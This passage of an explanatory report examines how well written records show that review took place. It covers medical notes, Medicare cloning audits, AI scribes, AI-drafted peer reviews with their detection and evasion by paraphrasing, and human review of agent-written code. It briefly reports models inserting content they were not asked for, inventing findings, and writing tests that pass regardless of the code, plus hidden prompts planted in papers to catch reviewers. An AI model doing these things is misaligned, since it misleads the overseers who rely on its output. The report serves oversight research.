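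Documented examinations were more likely to lack support when they had little to do with the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, observers could not corroborate 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas (5%), compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose or throat (82%). Among patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, observers corroborated most documented heart and lung examinations but could not corroborate 22 of 26 ear, nose or throat examinations.

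This is reassuring for patients, because doctors seem to have carried out most of the examinations that mattered. But the note isn't necessarily good evidence of those examinations. Doctors nearly always examine the abdomen of someone with abdominal pain, so the prior probability of that examination was high even without the note. The note would have been most useful as evidence of less predictable examinations, but its claims about those were often unsupported.

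Observation supported similar shares of the notes whether or not a human scribe helped write them. At one hospital, scribes, whose work AI scribes now do in many clinics, helped with nearly all the notes. With a scribe, observation supported 36.7% of the documented symptom review and 53.6% of the documented examination, compared with 40.1% and 52.8% without one. The study was too small to detect modest differences between the two groups. It also included only nine doctors from a single training programme, so it can't show how common unsupported entries are elsewhere.

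### Actors with hidden recorders

In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) used actors as patients to avoid the effects of a visible observer. Eight trained actors, each playing one of four scripted cases, visited 36 physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the appointments. The researchers then compared the recordings with the physicians' 105 notes.

The researchers counted 636 errors, and 90% of the notes contained at least one. In 455 cases the physician left out a finding that had come up during the visit, and in the other 181 the physician charted something that, judging by the recording, never took place. Omissions were more common, but additions do more damage to the note as evidence. When a note doesn't mention a question, a reader can still wonder whether the doctor asked it, but a documented answer leaves little reason to wonder.

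The researchers also compared the billing level that each visit's note supported with the level that its recording supported. The note supported a higher level in 21 visits and a lower one in 4. Forty notes supported a level 4 charge, 74% more than the 23 recordings that did. Random errors should have produced about as many notes that were too low as too high. But the imbalance doesn't prove that anyone meant to overcharge, because a template that adds findings by default would also raise the billing level.

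A sound recording captures the questions a doctor asks but not a silent look at the throat or skin, so the method is more reliable for checking what doctors asked than what they examined.

Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) used the same technique with 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*. Actors made 217 visits, and the researchers called an item "fictitious" if the clinician documented it but the recording contained no sign of it. The rate of fictitious items fell from 18% to 16% after the clinicians received reports on their own performance and a coaching call, a statistically significant but small improvement.

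All of the clinicians had agreed to receive four actors over 18 months, so they knew that any new patient might be one. The researchers emailed after each visit to ask whether the clinician had suspected an actor, and clinicians had done so in only 19 of the 92 visits for which they replied. Knowing about the study evidently did not stop them from documenting things they hadn't done. The two actor studies share senior researchers who have argued for wider use of this method, so their findings are not fully independent.

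In a Veterans Affairs study, Michael Weiner and colleagues video-recorded 49 appointments between 11 clinicians and real patients, with everyone's consent, and compared the transcripts with the notes. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The researchers thought templates had probably contributed, but noted that templates can also make notes more thorough by reminding clinicians of things they might otherwise forget.

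### The case for copying, and the comparison with paper

Steinkamp and colleagues defend copying as a sensible response to badly designed software. EHRs require a new document for every visit, or every day of a hospital stay, even though much of what matters about a patient stays the same. Doctors carry important facts forward into the latest note because few of their colleagues have time to search hundreds of old ones. A ban on copying would leave those facts scattered across the record. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a shared document that staff update over time, with earlier versions kept for legal purposes.

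Automatic transfer can also prevent mistakes. *The effect of nursing participation in the design of a critical care information system* describes a Chinese hospital that began feeding data from patient monitors directly into nursing records. Staff found wrong data in 35 of 500 paper records but only 7 of 450 electronic ones, and missing data in 78 of the paper records and 16 of the electronic ones. Because these figures concern measurements that a machine had already taken, they support importing a heart rate but not letting a template fill in an exam finding, such as a soft abdomen.

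Copying spreads old errors. In the intensive care study, notes with a larger share of copied text tended to contain more outdated statements, although the correlation was weak (0.22). The reviewer checked only the copied passages, so the study can't show whether the residents would have made fewer mistakes by typing everything.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of paper and electronic notes comes from Beaumont Hospital in Royal Oak, Michigan, which switched to an EHR in July 2012. Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, reviewed 500 notes from before and after the change. They chose patients whose condition guaranteed a particular physical finding, so they could identify errors without having seen the patient. For example, a note describing two normal legs in a patient with an amputated leg had to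 be wrong. According to Fierce Healthcare, the five conditions included leg amputation, a narrowed heart valve and a stroke that had weakened one side of the body.

| Expected finding | Paper | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Documented correctly | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Documented incorrectly | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| Left out | 41.2% | 17.6% |

Doctors documented the right finding about equally often on paper and in the EHR. When they didn't record it correctly on paper, they usually left it out, and the researchers suspected that they were short of time. In the EHR, they more often recorded something wrong, which the researchers attributed to templates, copied notes and macros, which insert stored text.

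The electronic notes were worse evidence than the paper ones. When doctors recorded something about the expected finding, it was correct about 93% of the time on paper (54.4 ÷ 58.8) and about 71% of the time in the EHR (58.4 ÷ 82.8). The electronic notes also had fewer gaps to warn readers that an examination might not have happened. The comparison covers one hospital during its first year with a new system, so doctors may have improved with practice.

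### What a complete note was worth

Medical records were never perfect evidence of what a clinician had done. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, covers studies that compared medical records with other accounts of the same visits. In the one study that used direct observation, clinicians recorded a median of 60% of the services they had provided and about 10% of those they had not. Dividing 60 by 10 gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 6, which is imprecise because it combines medians across different services.

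The value of a record as evidence varied greatly with what it described. One study in the review found that doctors recorded 31% of the advice they gave about smoking, but recorded such advice only 1% of the time when they hadn't given it. An entry was therefore about 31 times as likely if the advice had been given, which made it strong evidence even though most of these conversations went unrecorded. In a study that compared records with accounts from actors posing as patients, the records listed 70% of the necessary actions that were taken and 36% of those that weren't. That ratio is only about 1.9, so the record would count as no help on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale.

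The emergency department study shows that, by the late 2010s, an auditor could learn little about how much a doctor had asked a patient from how much the doctor had documented. Doctors who used the stock sentence to cover all 14 body systems had discussed a median of 5 with the patient. Doctors who documented every system directly had discussed a median of 4.

Specific details were still stronger evidence of an examination than a complete set of normal findings, because a template could report a normal abdomen for every patient but not the exact spot where one patient felt pain. A doctor who hadn't examined the patient would have had to copy that detail from a colleague or make it up.

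## How Medicare auditors responded to cloned notes

Medicare bases doctors' pay largely on what they write, so copied and auto-filled notes soon became a problem for its auditors. CMS, the agency that runs the programme, leaves most of the checking to private contractors. Medicare Administrative Contractors process and pay claims. Recovery Audit Contractors look for past payments that were too high or too low. Zone Program Integrity Contractors investigated suspected fraud in the early 2010s, and Unified Program Integrity Contractors have since replaced them.

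Medicare auditors all work from documents, mainly to decide whether Medicare should pay. CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024) tells reviewers to check that a service was covered, correctly coded and medically necessary, meaning reasonable and necessary to diagnose or treat the patient. Payment and recovery contractors may not spend review money on breaches that don't affect payment. Reviewers are therefore interested in a false sentence in a note mainly if the bill depends on it.

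Contractors can review a claim before paying it or afterwards, when they can demand the money back. They can examine any claim but receive too many to examine them all. If billing data suggest a problem with a particular doctor, the contractor usually requests the records behind 20 to 40 claims, a sample known as a probe. In serious cases, it can then review all of the doctor's claims before paying them.

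### The cloning rule

By 2012 Medicare contractors were warning doctors that they would not pay for visits documented with cloned notes, but the contractors defined cloning differently. Palmetto GBA's *Medical Record Cloning* defines it as "documentation that is worded exactly like previous entries". CGS Administrators' *Electronic Medical Record Tips* (2012) defines it as notes that are identical from one patient to another. NGS Medicare's *Cloned Documentation Could Result in Medicare Denials for Payment* covers both kinds of repetition and includes notes that are only similar to earlier ones.

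The penalty was the same under all three. Cloned notes do not show medical necessity, so the contractor would refuse payment and recover anything it had already paid. The reasoning is that patients differ, and a note that would fit any of them does not show why a particular patient needed the service. A contractor could apply the rule without proving that the doctor had skipped an examination, which it had no way to prove.

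The rule tested the wording of notes. Palmetto GBA accepts copying and templates but objects when they make notes read alike, though notes can also read alike for innocent reasons. A patient with stable heart failure may have the same findings in March as in January, and a doctor who listens to fifty healthy chests has little reason to describe them differently.

Romney and Hayward (2014), whose law firm advises doctors and hospitals, objected in *Emerging EHR Risks* that an auditor may be unable to tell from the record whether an identical entry was pasted in carelessly or describes the patient accurately. They thought a doctor could defend a note more easily if it contained data unique to the visit, such as temperature or blood pressure. Such data would help show that the visit took place, but would be weaker evidence that the doctor examined the patient, since a nurse often takes these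 measurements and many templates import them automatically.

NGS Medicare allowed doctors not to write out a patient's history again if they recorded that it hadn't changed and where to find the earlier version. This is sensible because it spares other readers the repeated text. But a template can insert "reviewed, no change" as easily as it can insert normal examination findings.

Little evidence suggests that the rule reduced copying. In both the Penn Medicine and intensive-care studies, the share of repeated or copied text rose in later years. Neither study was designed to measure the rule's effect, and copying might have grown faster without it. Still, a doctor who pasted text in those years saved time on every note and ran a small risk of having a claim denied.

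### Why contractors could not find the copies

The risk was small partly because contractors had trouble finding cloned notes. In January 2013, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which audits the department's programmes, sent questionnaires to 18 contractors. All replied, and the office reported the results in *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014). The survey also asked about over-documentation, the insertion of false or irrelevant text to make a visit look more thorough than it was.

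| Contractors that reported they could or did: | Payment (8) | Fraud (6) | Recovery (4) | All (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify copied text in EHRs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Identify copied text on paper | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Identify over-documentation in EHRs | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Use audit logs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The figures come from the contractors' own accounts, which the Inspector General did not verify. A contractor that answered yes may have caught very few copies, so the figures are better read as an upper limit.

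Fraud specialists had the largest drop in their ability to identify copied text when records became electronic. All six could identify it in paper records, but only three could in electronic ones. Paper offers clues such as handwriting, which an EHR replaces with uniform type. Only four of the 18 contractors did extra checks on electronic records, such as confirming the electronic signature or asking whether the doctor could alter entries later.

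Over-documentation was easier to spot than copied text because a reviewer can see it in the record for a single visit. A note about a sprained ankle that covers fourteen body systems looks odd on its own. But "Lungs clear, no wheeze" reads the same whether the doctor typed it after listening to the chest, pasted it from last month's note or accepted it from a template, and someone reviewing one claim normally sees only the records that support it.

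A reviewer needs to see other notes with the same words to recognise a copy, and which notes to compare depends on how the doctor copied. Suppose a contractor requests the note from one visit for each of 30 patients. If the doctor used a template, the same paragraph may appear in all 30. But the notes may look quite different from one another if the doctor copied each patient's own notes forward, and the reviewer will see the repetition only after obtaining earlier notes for the same patients. The Inspector General thought the fraud contractors did better partly because they were more likely to look at several claims together.

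Audit logs, which automatically record who changed what and when, gave contractors a way to check records without making that comparison. One contractor used logs to verify that a doctor hadn't altered the record after the date of care, and another used them to check that entries were authentic. The Inspector General recommended that CMS direct all its contractors to use audit logs. CMS agreed only in part, saying that logs would not suit every case and that reading them takes special training. It agreed fully to give contractors guidance on detecting fraud in EHRs. At the time, two of the 18 contractors reported receiving any CMS guidance on copied language in the previous two years.

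Progress was slow. *Office of Inspector General Continues to Call for EHR Fraud Prevention* (National Law Review, 2016) reports that the Inspector General listed fixing the weakness among its top 25 unimplemented recommendations in 2015 and was still pressing CMS for a comprehensive plan in 2016. Meanwhile, the government had committed more than $22.5 billion to persuading doctors and hospitals to adopt the software.

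Comparing notes has become easier since then. UTHealth Houston's *Why Clear Clinical Notes Matter (and Why Longer Isn’t Better)*, a compliance page for the university's clinicians, describes a process in which automated systems check the billing codes, text-scanning tools check clarity and consistency, and people read only the records that stand out. CMS's manual encourages payment contractors to use screening software, but it forbids them to deny a claim just because it fails one screening criterion. A person has to decide each claim. This is an important protection when notes are cloned, because software can establish that two passages match but not why.

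### Removing the reward for extra text

The payment reform of 2021 ended the link between the fee for an office visit and the number of history and examination elements in the note. Under the old rules, a complete review of systems had to cover at least ten body systems, but Medicare's guidelines allowed doctors to cover those they hadn't documented individually with a statement that all other systems were negative. The stock sentence that inflated the emergency department notes was therefore an accepted way to meet a billing requirement.

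Doctors now choose the billing level of an office visit by medical decision-making or by the total time they spend on it that day. Decision-making has three parts: the number and difficulty of the problems, the information the doctor has to review, and the risk to the patient. Two of the three must reach the level billed. Doctors still take a history and examine the patient as far as the case requires.

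The cloning rule and the 2014 recommendations could deter a doctor from adding a dozen normal findings to the note about the sprained ankle only if a contractor was likely to notice, which it usually wasn't. Since the reform, the extra findings don't increase the doctor's payment, whether or not anyone notices them, so auditors don't have to work out how they got into the note.

Removing the reward did not make notes shorter, at least at first. *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) compared records from several hundred US healthcare organisations before and after the reform. Doctors billed a larger share of visits at the highest levels, but note length and time spent in the EHR hardly changed. The data ended in April 2021, four months after the new rules took effect, so the study could have missed a slower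 response.

One likely reason is that templates keep inserting text until somebody rewrites them. The reform gave doctors less reason to pad notes, but no particular reason to delete the padding they already had. Many doctors also believe that a long note protects them if a patient sues, so money was never the only motive for writing one.

It also moved the financial incentive to other parts of the note. A doctor who wants a higher fee now has reason to make the problems sound more complicated or to record more minutes. For an established patient, 30 minutes is enough for a level 4 visit. In DecisionHealth's *Contractor medical director* (2026), medical directors at Medicare's contractors warn that recording the same time for every patient can raise suspicion in an audit. This applies the rule against cloned notes to recorded times, and it is at least as easy to get around, because a doctor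 who wants to invent times can write 31, 34 and 38 minutes instead of 30 for everyone.

### Federal guidance on AI

Federal bodies have so far dealt with AI in medical records piecemeal, including in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover patients in return for a monthly payment from CMS. CMS pays more for sicker patients and works out how sick they are from the diagnoses their doctors submit. An additional diagnosis can therefore raise the payment even if the patient receives no additional care.

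The HHS Office of Inspector General published its *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance* on 3 February 2026. The guidance's list of potentially abusive practices, as quoted by the law firm Frier Levitt, includes querying doctors through the EHR, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", to add diagnoses that patients did not have. The list also covers diagnoses that had no effect on the patient's care and the failure to withdraw a diagnosis after a chart review has shown it to be unsupported.

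The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. But Frier Levitt expects it to matter in court, because a doctor or insurer who continues a practice the Inspector General has publicly described will find it harder to claim ignorance.

Its test suits AI better than the cloning rule does because it concerns the patient's condition and treatment. Suppose an EHR prompt suggests chronic kidney disease, the doctor clicks to accept, and the software writes a sentence specific to that patient. To decide whether the diagnosis belongs in the record, an auditor would look for abnormal kidney tests, a changed prescription or a referral. HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts* (2026) likewise advises people who assign billing codes to treat a prompt as a lead that needs support elsewhere in the record.

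But this evidence that the patient has the disease doesn't show that the doctor considered the prompt before accepting it, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it will also be right whenever the software is right.

CMS took up AI-written notes more directly in July 2026, in its proposed rule on doctors' fees for 2027. Medicare adjusts many clinicians' payments according to a performance score, and the proposal would give credit towards that score to clinicians who set policies for evaluating and monitoring AI tools. HCC Buddy's *CMS proposes a MIPS activity for AI governance* (2026) quotes "AI-generated notes with clinician review" as one of the qualifying examples. Having a policy doesn't ensure that doctors read drafts before signing them, and the description doesn't specify what the review has to include or how anyone would show that it happened.

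Medicare's signature rule for AI-transcribed records has the same gap, because a signature establishes who is responsible for the note but doesn't show whether that person read it.

AI scribes may also be changing what doctors bill. PTAC's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a background paper for a committee that advises HHS on payment, cites evidence that clinicians who use them document more diagnoses and bill more high-level visits. Some of this could be upcoding, billing for more serious illness or more complex care than the patient had. It could equally be work that doctors always did but used to leave out of the note. Billing totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The paper mentions random audits that compare the audio with the approved note as a way to find out.

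### When every note is worded differently

Generative AI defeats the test at the centre of the cloning rule. Templates and copying leave repeated text, but a language model can write a new sentence each time. Given a list of 30 patients with their ages and complaints, it can write 30 different records of a normal chest examination. One might mention good air entry on both sides, and another the absence of wheeze in a patient with a cough. Each would meet the demand for an individual note even if the doctor had not listened to any of the patients' chests.

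An AI assistant can rewrite a patient's note from the day before, changing the words but keeping the old information, including any mistakes. A search for repeated runs of words, like the one in the Penn Medicine study, would miss this copying.

Suppose 80% of notes pass a check for repeated wording when the doctor did the examination, and 20% pass when the doctor skipped it. A pass is then four times as likely after a real examination as after a skipped one. If the doctors who skip examinations start using an AI assistant and 75% of their notes pass, a pass is only about 1.07 times as likely after a real examination (80 ÷ 75), so it gives an auditor almost no evidence that the examination took place.

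A failed check also loses most of its value as evidence. Failure was once four times as likely when the doctor had skipped the examination (80% against 20%), but is now only 1.25 times as likely (25% against 20%). Many of the notes that still fail will come from conscientious doctors with old-fashioned templates. A contractor that kept enforcing the rule would increasingly penalise these doctors while paying better-equipped colleagues who had skipped the examination.

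AI scribes work from a recording of a real visit, unlike an assistant that writes from a list of complaints, so their notes should be better evidence of what the doctor and patient discussed. The physical examination is harder to capture because, as the PTAC paper points out, a recording misses what the clinician sees or feels but doesn't say aloud. If a note includes a finding that nobody mentioned, the doctor may have added it after examining the patient, a template may have supplied it, or the model may have made it up, and the sentence could look the same in each case.

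In ICD10monitor's *Why AI-Generated Notes Pose the Same Risks as Chart Cloning*, the compliance consultant Timothy Powell argues that AI notes are as easy to recognise as pasted ones. He points to stock opening phrases, reviews of systems far more complete than a busy doctor would write, and a formal tone unlike the doctor's other notes. AI notes may also contradict themselves, reporting no chest pain in one section and chest discomfort in another, and system logs may show when the software generated the text. UTHealth Houston's *Trust but Verify* gives auditors a similar list of warning signs, which also includes notes much longer than the doctor used to write, a rise in high-level billing, and findings recorded in the note but never discussed.

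These lists draw on professional experience, and neither includes figures on how often the signs appear in AI notes or ordinary ones. Style is also easy to change. Powell recommends that clinicians personalise their prompts and edit the output so that a generic "AI voice" doesn't dominate the record. A doctor who follows this advice removes several of the signs on the list.

Even perfect detection of AI writing would be less useful to auditors every year. Medicare allows physicians to use AI scribes, and CMS has cited an estimate that 25% of US physicians do, a figure HCC Buddy traces to a vendor's survey. A doctor who examines every patient and one who examines none may use the same product, so recognising its style does not help an auditor tell them apart.

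The signs that concern content are more useful. A careful reader should have caught a note that both reports and denies chest pain, so the contradiction is evidence against a thorough review, whoever wrote the note. Findings that the note never discusses are also worth following up, particularly if they affect the bill. An auditor can look for both without deciding whether AI was involved. But software that checks its own drafts could remove contradictions before the doctor opens the note, and their absence would then not be evidence that the doctor had read it.

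## Written rationales and comments

Traditionally, a written rationale showed other people that the reviewer had thought about the case, and writing it made the reviewer think.

Suppose an AI system recommends placing a job seeker in the category with the least support because of a two-year employment gap. An official has to confirm or change the recommendation and give reasons in a letter. While looking for something to write about the gap, the official finds that the job seeker spent those years caring for a parent, and changes the category. Anyone who reads the letter can tell that the official looked into the gap.

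If an assistant drafts the letter, readers can no longer infer this. The official may also never look into the gap, because a plausible reason is already on the screen, and checking a reason for faults is easier to skip than finding one.

A written rationale may not show that an official thought a case through, even when the official did. For example, an official might study the file, decide, and only then ask an AI assistant to write the letter giving the reasons.

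### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The most precise measurements of the first function come from hiring, where a tailored cover letter shows that the applicant has read the job description. Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024.

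A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, with most weight on signs that the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. A letter that nearly matched another by the same freelancer lost its points for tailoring. The site's click data also showed how long each freelancer took to apply after opening the job description.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored ones, and those hired with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

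| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut equivalent to a more tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Letters became more tailored while freelancers spent less time on them. The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and letters written with it scored 11.9 on average. Among these letters, the ones freelancers spent more time on tended to score lower.

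The letters' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the freelancer from the difference. Time spent on the application still predicted a five-star result about as well as it had before ChatGPT. Employers couldn't see that time, and they could no longer judge it from the letter.

Other changes in the market may explain part of the fall in what employers would pay. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, so employers may have read each letter less closely. But that would not explain why the letters stopped predicting how well the work turned out.

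To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates of what would happen if letters became worthless, not observed changes.

A second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), is more reassuring. It found that employers responded to the AI tool by giving more weight to freelancers' past work on the site, and it found no effect on overall matching rates or wages over six months. An auditor whose only evidence is the reasons in a decision letter has no comparable record to use, and would probably be worse off than those employers if AI could write the reasons.

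### How many peer reviews AI writes

Scientific peer review is closer to oversight, because reviewers mainly produce written judgements of other people's work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

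The researchers ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for those under the permissive policy. It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Instructions hidden in the papers exposed some reviewers who had uploaded a paper to a model, but flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. Estimates of how many reviews broke the ban ranged from under 2% to almost half, depending on the method. The 1.5% and 22.5% figures are probably both underestimates, because the hidden instructions could catch only one kind of violation and survey respondents may have been more conscientious than other reviewers.

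Estimates for ICLR 2026 are just as unsettled. The 21% figure that Naito cites came from Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's method with a newer one on reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. Pangram's method classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as AI-refined, while the newer method put the shares at 5% and 61%. The true shares are unknown. The two methods give roughly similar totals for reviews with any AI involvement, 56% and 66%, but their estimates of the share that AI wrote outright differ nearly fivefold.

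Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on reviews whose origins they knew. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had access to modern language models, and used AI to produce other versions with varying amounts of human input. The table shows how often two commercial detectors labelled each kind of review "AI".

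| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote all of it | 0% | 1% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| AI wrote all of it | 98.3% | 95.8% |

Both detectors are good at recognising text that came entirely from AI or entirely from a person. But they also label as "AI" nearly all reviews in which a person supplied the main points and AI wrote the text. The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026 therefore probably includes some reviews to which a person contributed substantially.

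Counts of AI-written reviews can also understate how widely reviewers use AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which sorted reviews into just two classes, acknowledges that its figures probably miss many reviews that people wrote and AI polished. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram classed about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human.

Reviewers can make their use of AI harder to detect by paraphrasing the text. In one test, running fully AI-written reviews through a commercial paraphrasing tool cut the share that the detector Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 44.6%, although Pangram classed most of the others as mixed.

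### Why AI wording doesn't show that nobody read the paper

Suppose one reviewer spends three hours with a paper, lists five objections and asks an assistant to turn them into a review. Another uploads the paper without opening it and asks for a complete review. Based on the figures above, Pangram would label the first review "AI" 92.6% of the time and the second 98.3% of the time. The label is only about 1.06 times as likely for the second (98.3 ÷ 92.6), so it is almost useless for telling the two apart.

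A "human" label is not much better evidence that the reviewer read the paper, because a reviewer can skim the abstract and type two vague paragraphs without any help. Checks for repeated wording don't solve the problem either, because an AI assistant can phrase every review differently, as it can with medical notes.

A conference may still want to know who broke its rules on AI, but small error rates matter. NeurIPS 2025, another large conference, had more than 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had written all of them and used AI only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have produced 2,250 false accusations.

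Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points when asked only to improve the grammar and clarity of a review. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper under review or did not tell the model to preserve the content. A reviewer who asks for better English may therefore sign a criticism they never considered.

### Whether reviewers still think

The evidence on the second purpose, making the reviewer think, is less direct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) summarises two studies. Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of the result. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were then worse at understanding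 concepts, reading code and debugging.

Both results fit the idea that people learn about a subject by working through it themselves. But neither study tested experienced reviewers, who may find it easier to follow a draft in their own field and notice its flaws.

In the survey, 52.7% of the ICML reviewers who used language models said their engagement had not changed, 38.2% said it had increased, and 9.1% said it had fallen. More than four in five said they had read and checked the model's output very or extremely carefully. Reviewers have an interest in thinking of themselves as careful, which may have affected these answers. A few expressed concern, including one who admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

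In the randomised part of the experiment, paper scores and reviewers' confidence were almost the same under the two policies. If permission to use AI had badly damaged reviewers' judgement, some difference would probably have appeared. However, many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, and the permissive policy didn't allow reviewers to delegate their judgement. The average score could also stay the same while individual scores became less reliable.

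Part of the benefit of writing a rationale may come from expecting to defend it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less prone to automation bias. A reviewer who lets AI draft the rationale would still have this motive if someone were likely to ask about it in person. If nobody asks, a reviewer who is also spared the effort of writing may have little to prompt them to think about the decision.

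### Comments on AI-written code

AI now writes so much code that software teams need to know whether people are reading it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that output had risen while human review comments per line of code had fallen.

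Counts of human comments on GitHub vary widely between studies. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and only 15.9% showed any human participation. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which drew on the same dataset, found human comments on all but 1,249 of 11,048 agent-written pull requests, or about 89%.

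The studies selected different pull requests and counted different things. The second included only closed requests in more popular projects, with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) instead of 100. It also counted any human comment, even if it was unrelated to reviewing the code. A figure for "human-reviewed" changes therefore means little without the study's definition of the term.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people took part about equally often in agent-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects (30.1% and 30.8%). But 25.9% of human comments on the agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on the human-written changes.

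Someone who tells an agent to fix a formatting error has seen the error message but may not have read the code. The remaining comments do not all show that someone read the code either, because the study put short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed criticism. The researchers tried to separate the two but could not do so consistently.

Developers say they are less willing to accept a code change without further explanation when AI wrote it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Asked about a change that reorganises code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version that had passed automated tests without asking for more explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI-written version. The survey always asked about human-written code first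 and worded the second question slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller.

Polished text did little to reassure these reviewers. Their most common reason for postponing review of an AI-written change was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9% chose. When judging a newcomer's AI-written change, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to how the person responded to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile.

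These preferences make sense, since a person who doesn't understand a change will struggle to answer questions about it. But the contributor can pass written questions to an AI assistant and post its replies. If the exchange is entirely in writing, a good response to feedback may soon be as weak a sign of understanding as a good description is.

*Plausible Is Not Enough*, which reports other results from the same survey, suggests that many reviewers prefer to rely on themselves. When asked what would be enough to approve an AI-written change, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for a human-written change.

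Reviewers may not act as they say they do. The paper cites an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Two comments on the same change

Suppose an agent changes a shop's software to add a report that lists all orders between two dates. Two engineers approve the change, each with a comment.

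The first engineer writes that the code is clean, well structured and easy to follow. The second approves it for a trial but points out that the report leaves out orders from the afternoon of the final day. A report for 1 to 31 January misses an order placed at 3 p.m. on the 31st, because the code treats the end date as midnight at the start of that day.

The first comment could apply to thousands of changes and is hard to prove wrong. Anyone can test the second by creating an order at 3 p.m. on 31 January and running the report. If the order is missing from the report, the fault is real, whether a person or an AI found it.

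Before AI assistants, the second comment was also strong evidence that the engineer had reviewed the code. Suppose a comment naming a genuine fault appeared in 20% of real reviews but only 1% of skipped ones, perhaps because a colleague had mentioned the fault. Such a comment would raise the probability of a real review from 50% to 95%. With an assistant that finds faults well, the figures might be 30% and 25%, and the same comment would raise the probability to only about 55%.

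The comment is just as useful to the shop, which can fix the report before customers or accountants notice the missing orders. It is still strong evidence that somebody or something examined the code in detail, but it no longer shows that the engineer did. It is also not evidence that the rest of the code has no faults.

A checkable claim can also count against a review if it turns out to be false. If the order from 31 January does appear in the report, the engineer probably skipped the simplest check, which was to try the example before posting it. An assistant may have invented the fault, or the engineer may have misread the code.

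Teams can make such claims easier to verify by asking for an automated test with each one. Some developers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted tests that fail before a fix and pass after it. The initial failure matters because AI can write tests that pass whatever the code does, as one respondent described. A test that fails on the faulty report and passes on the corrected one has at least detected the difference between them.

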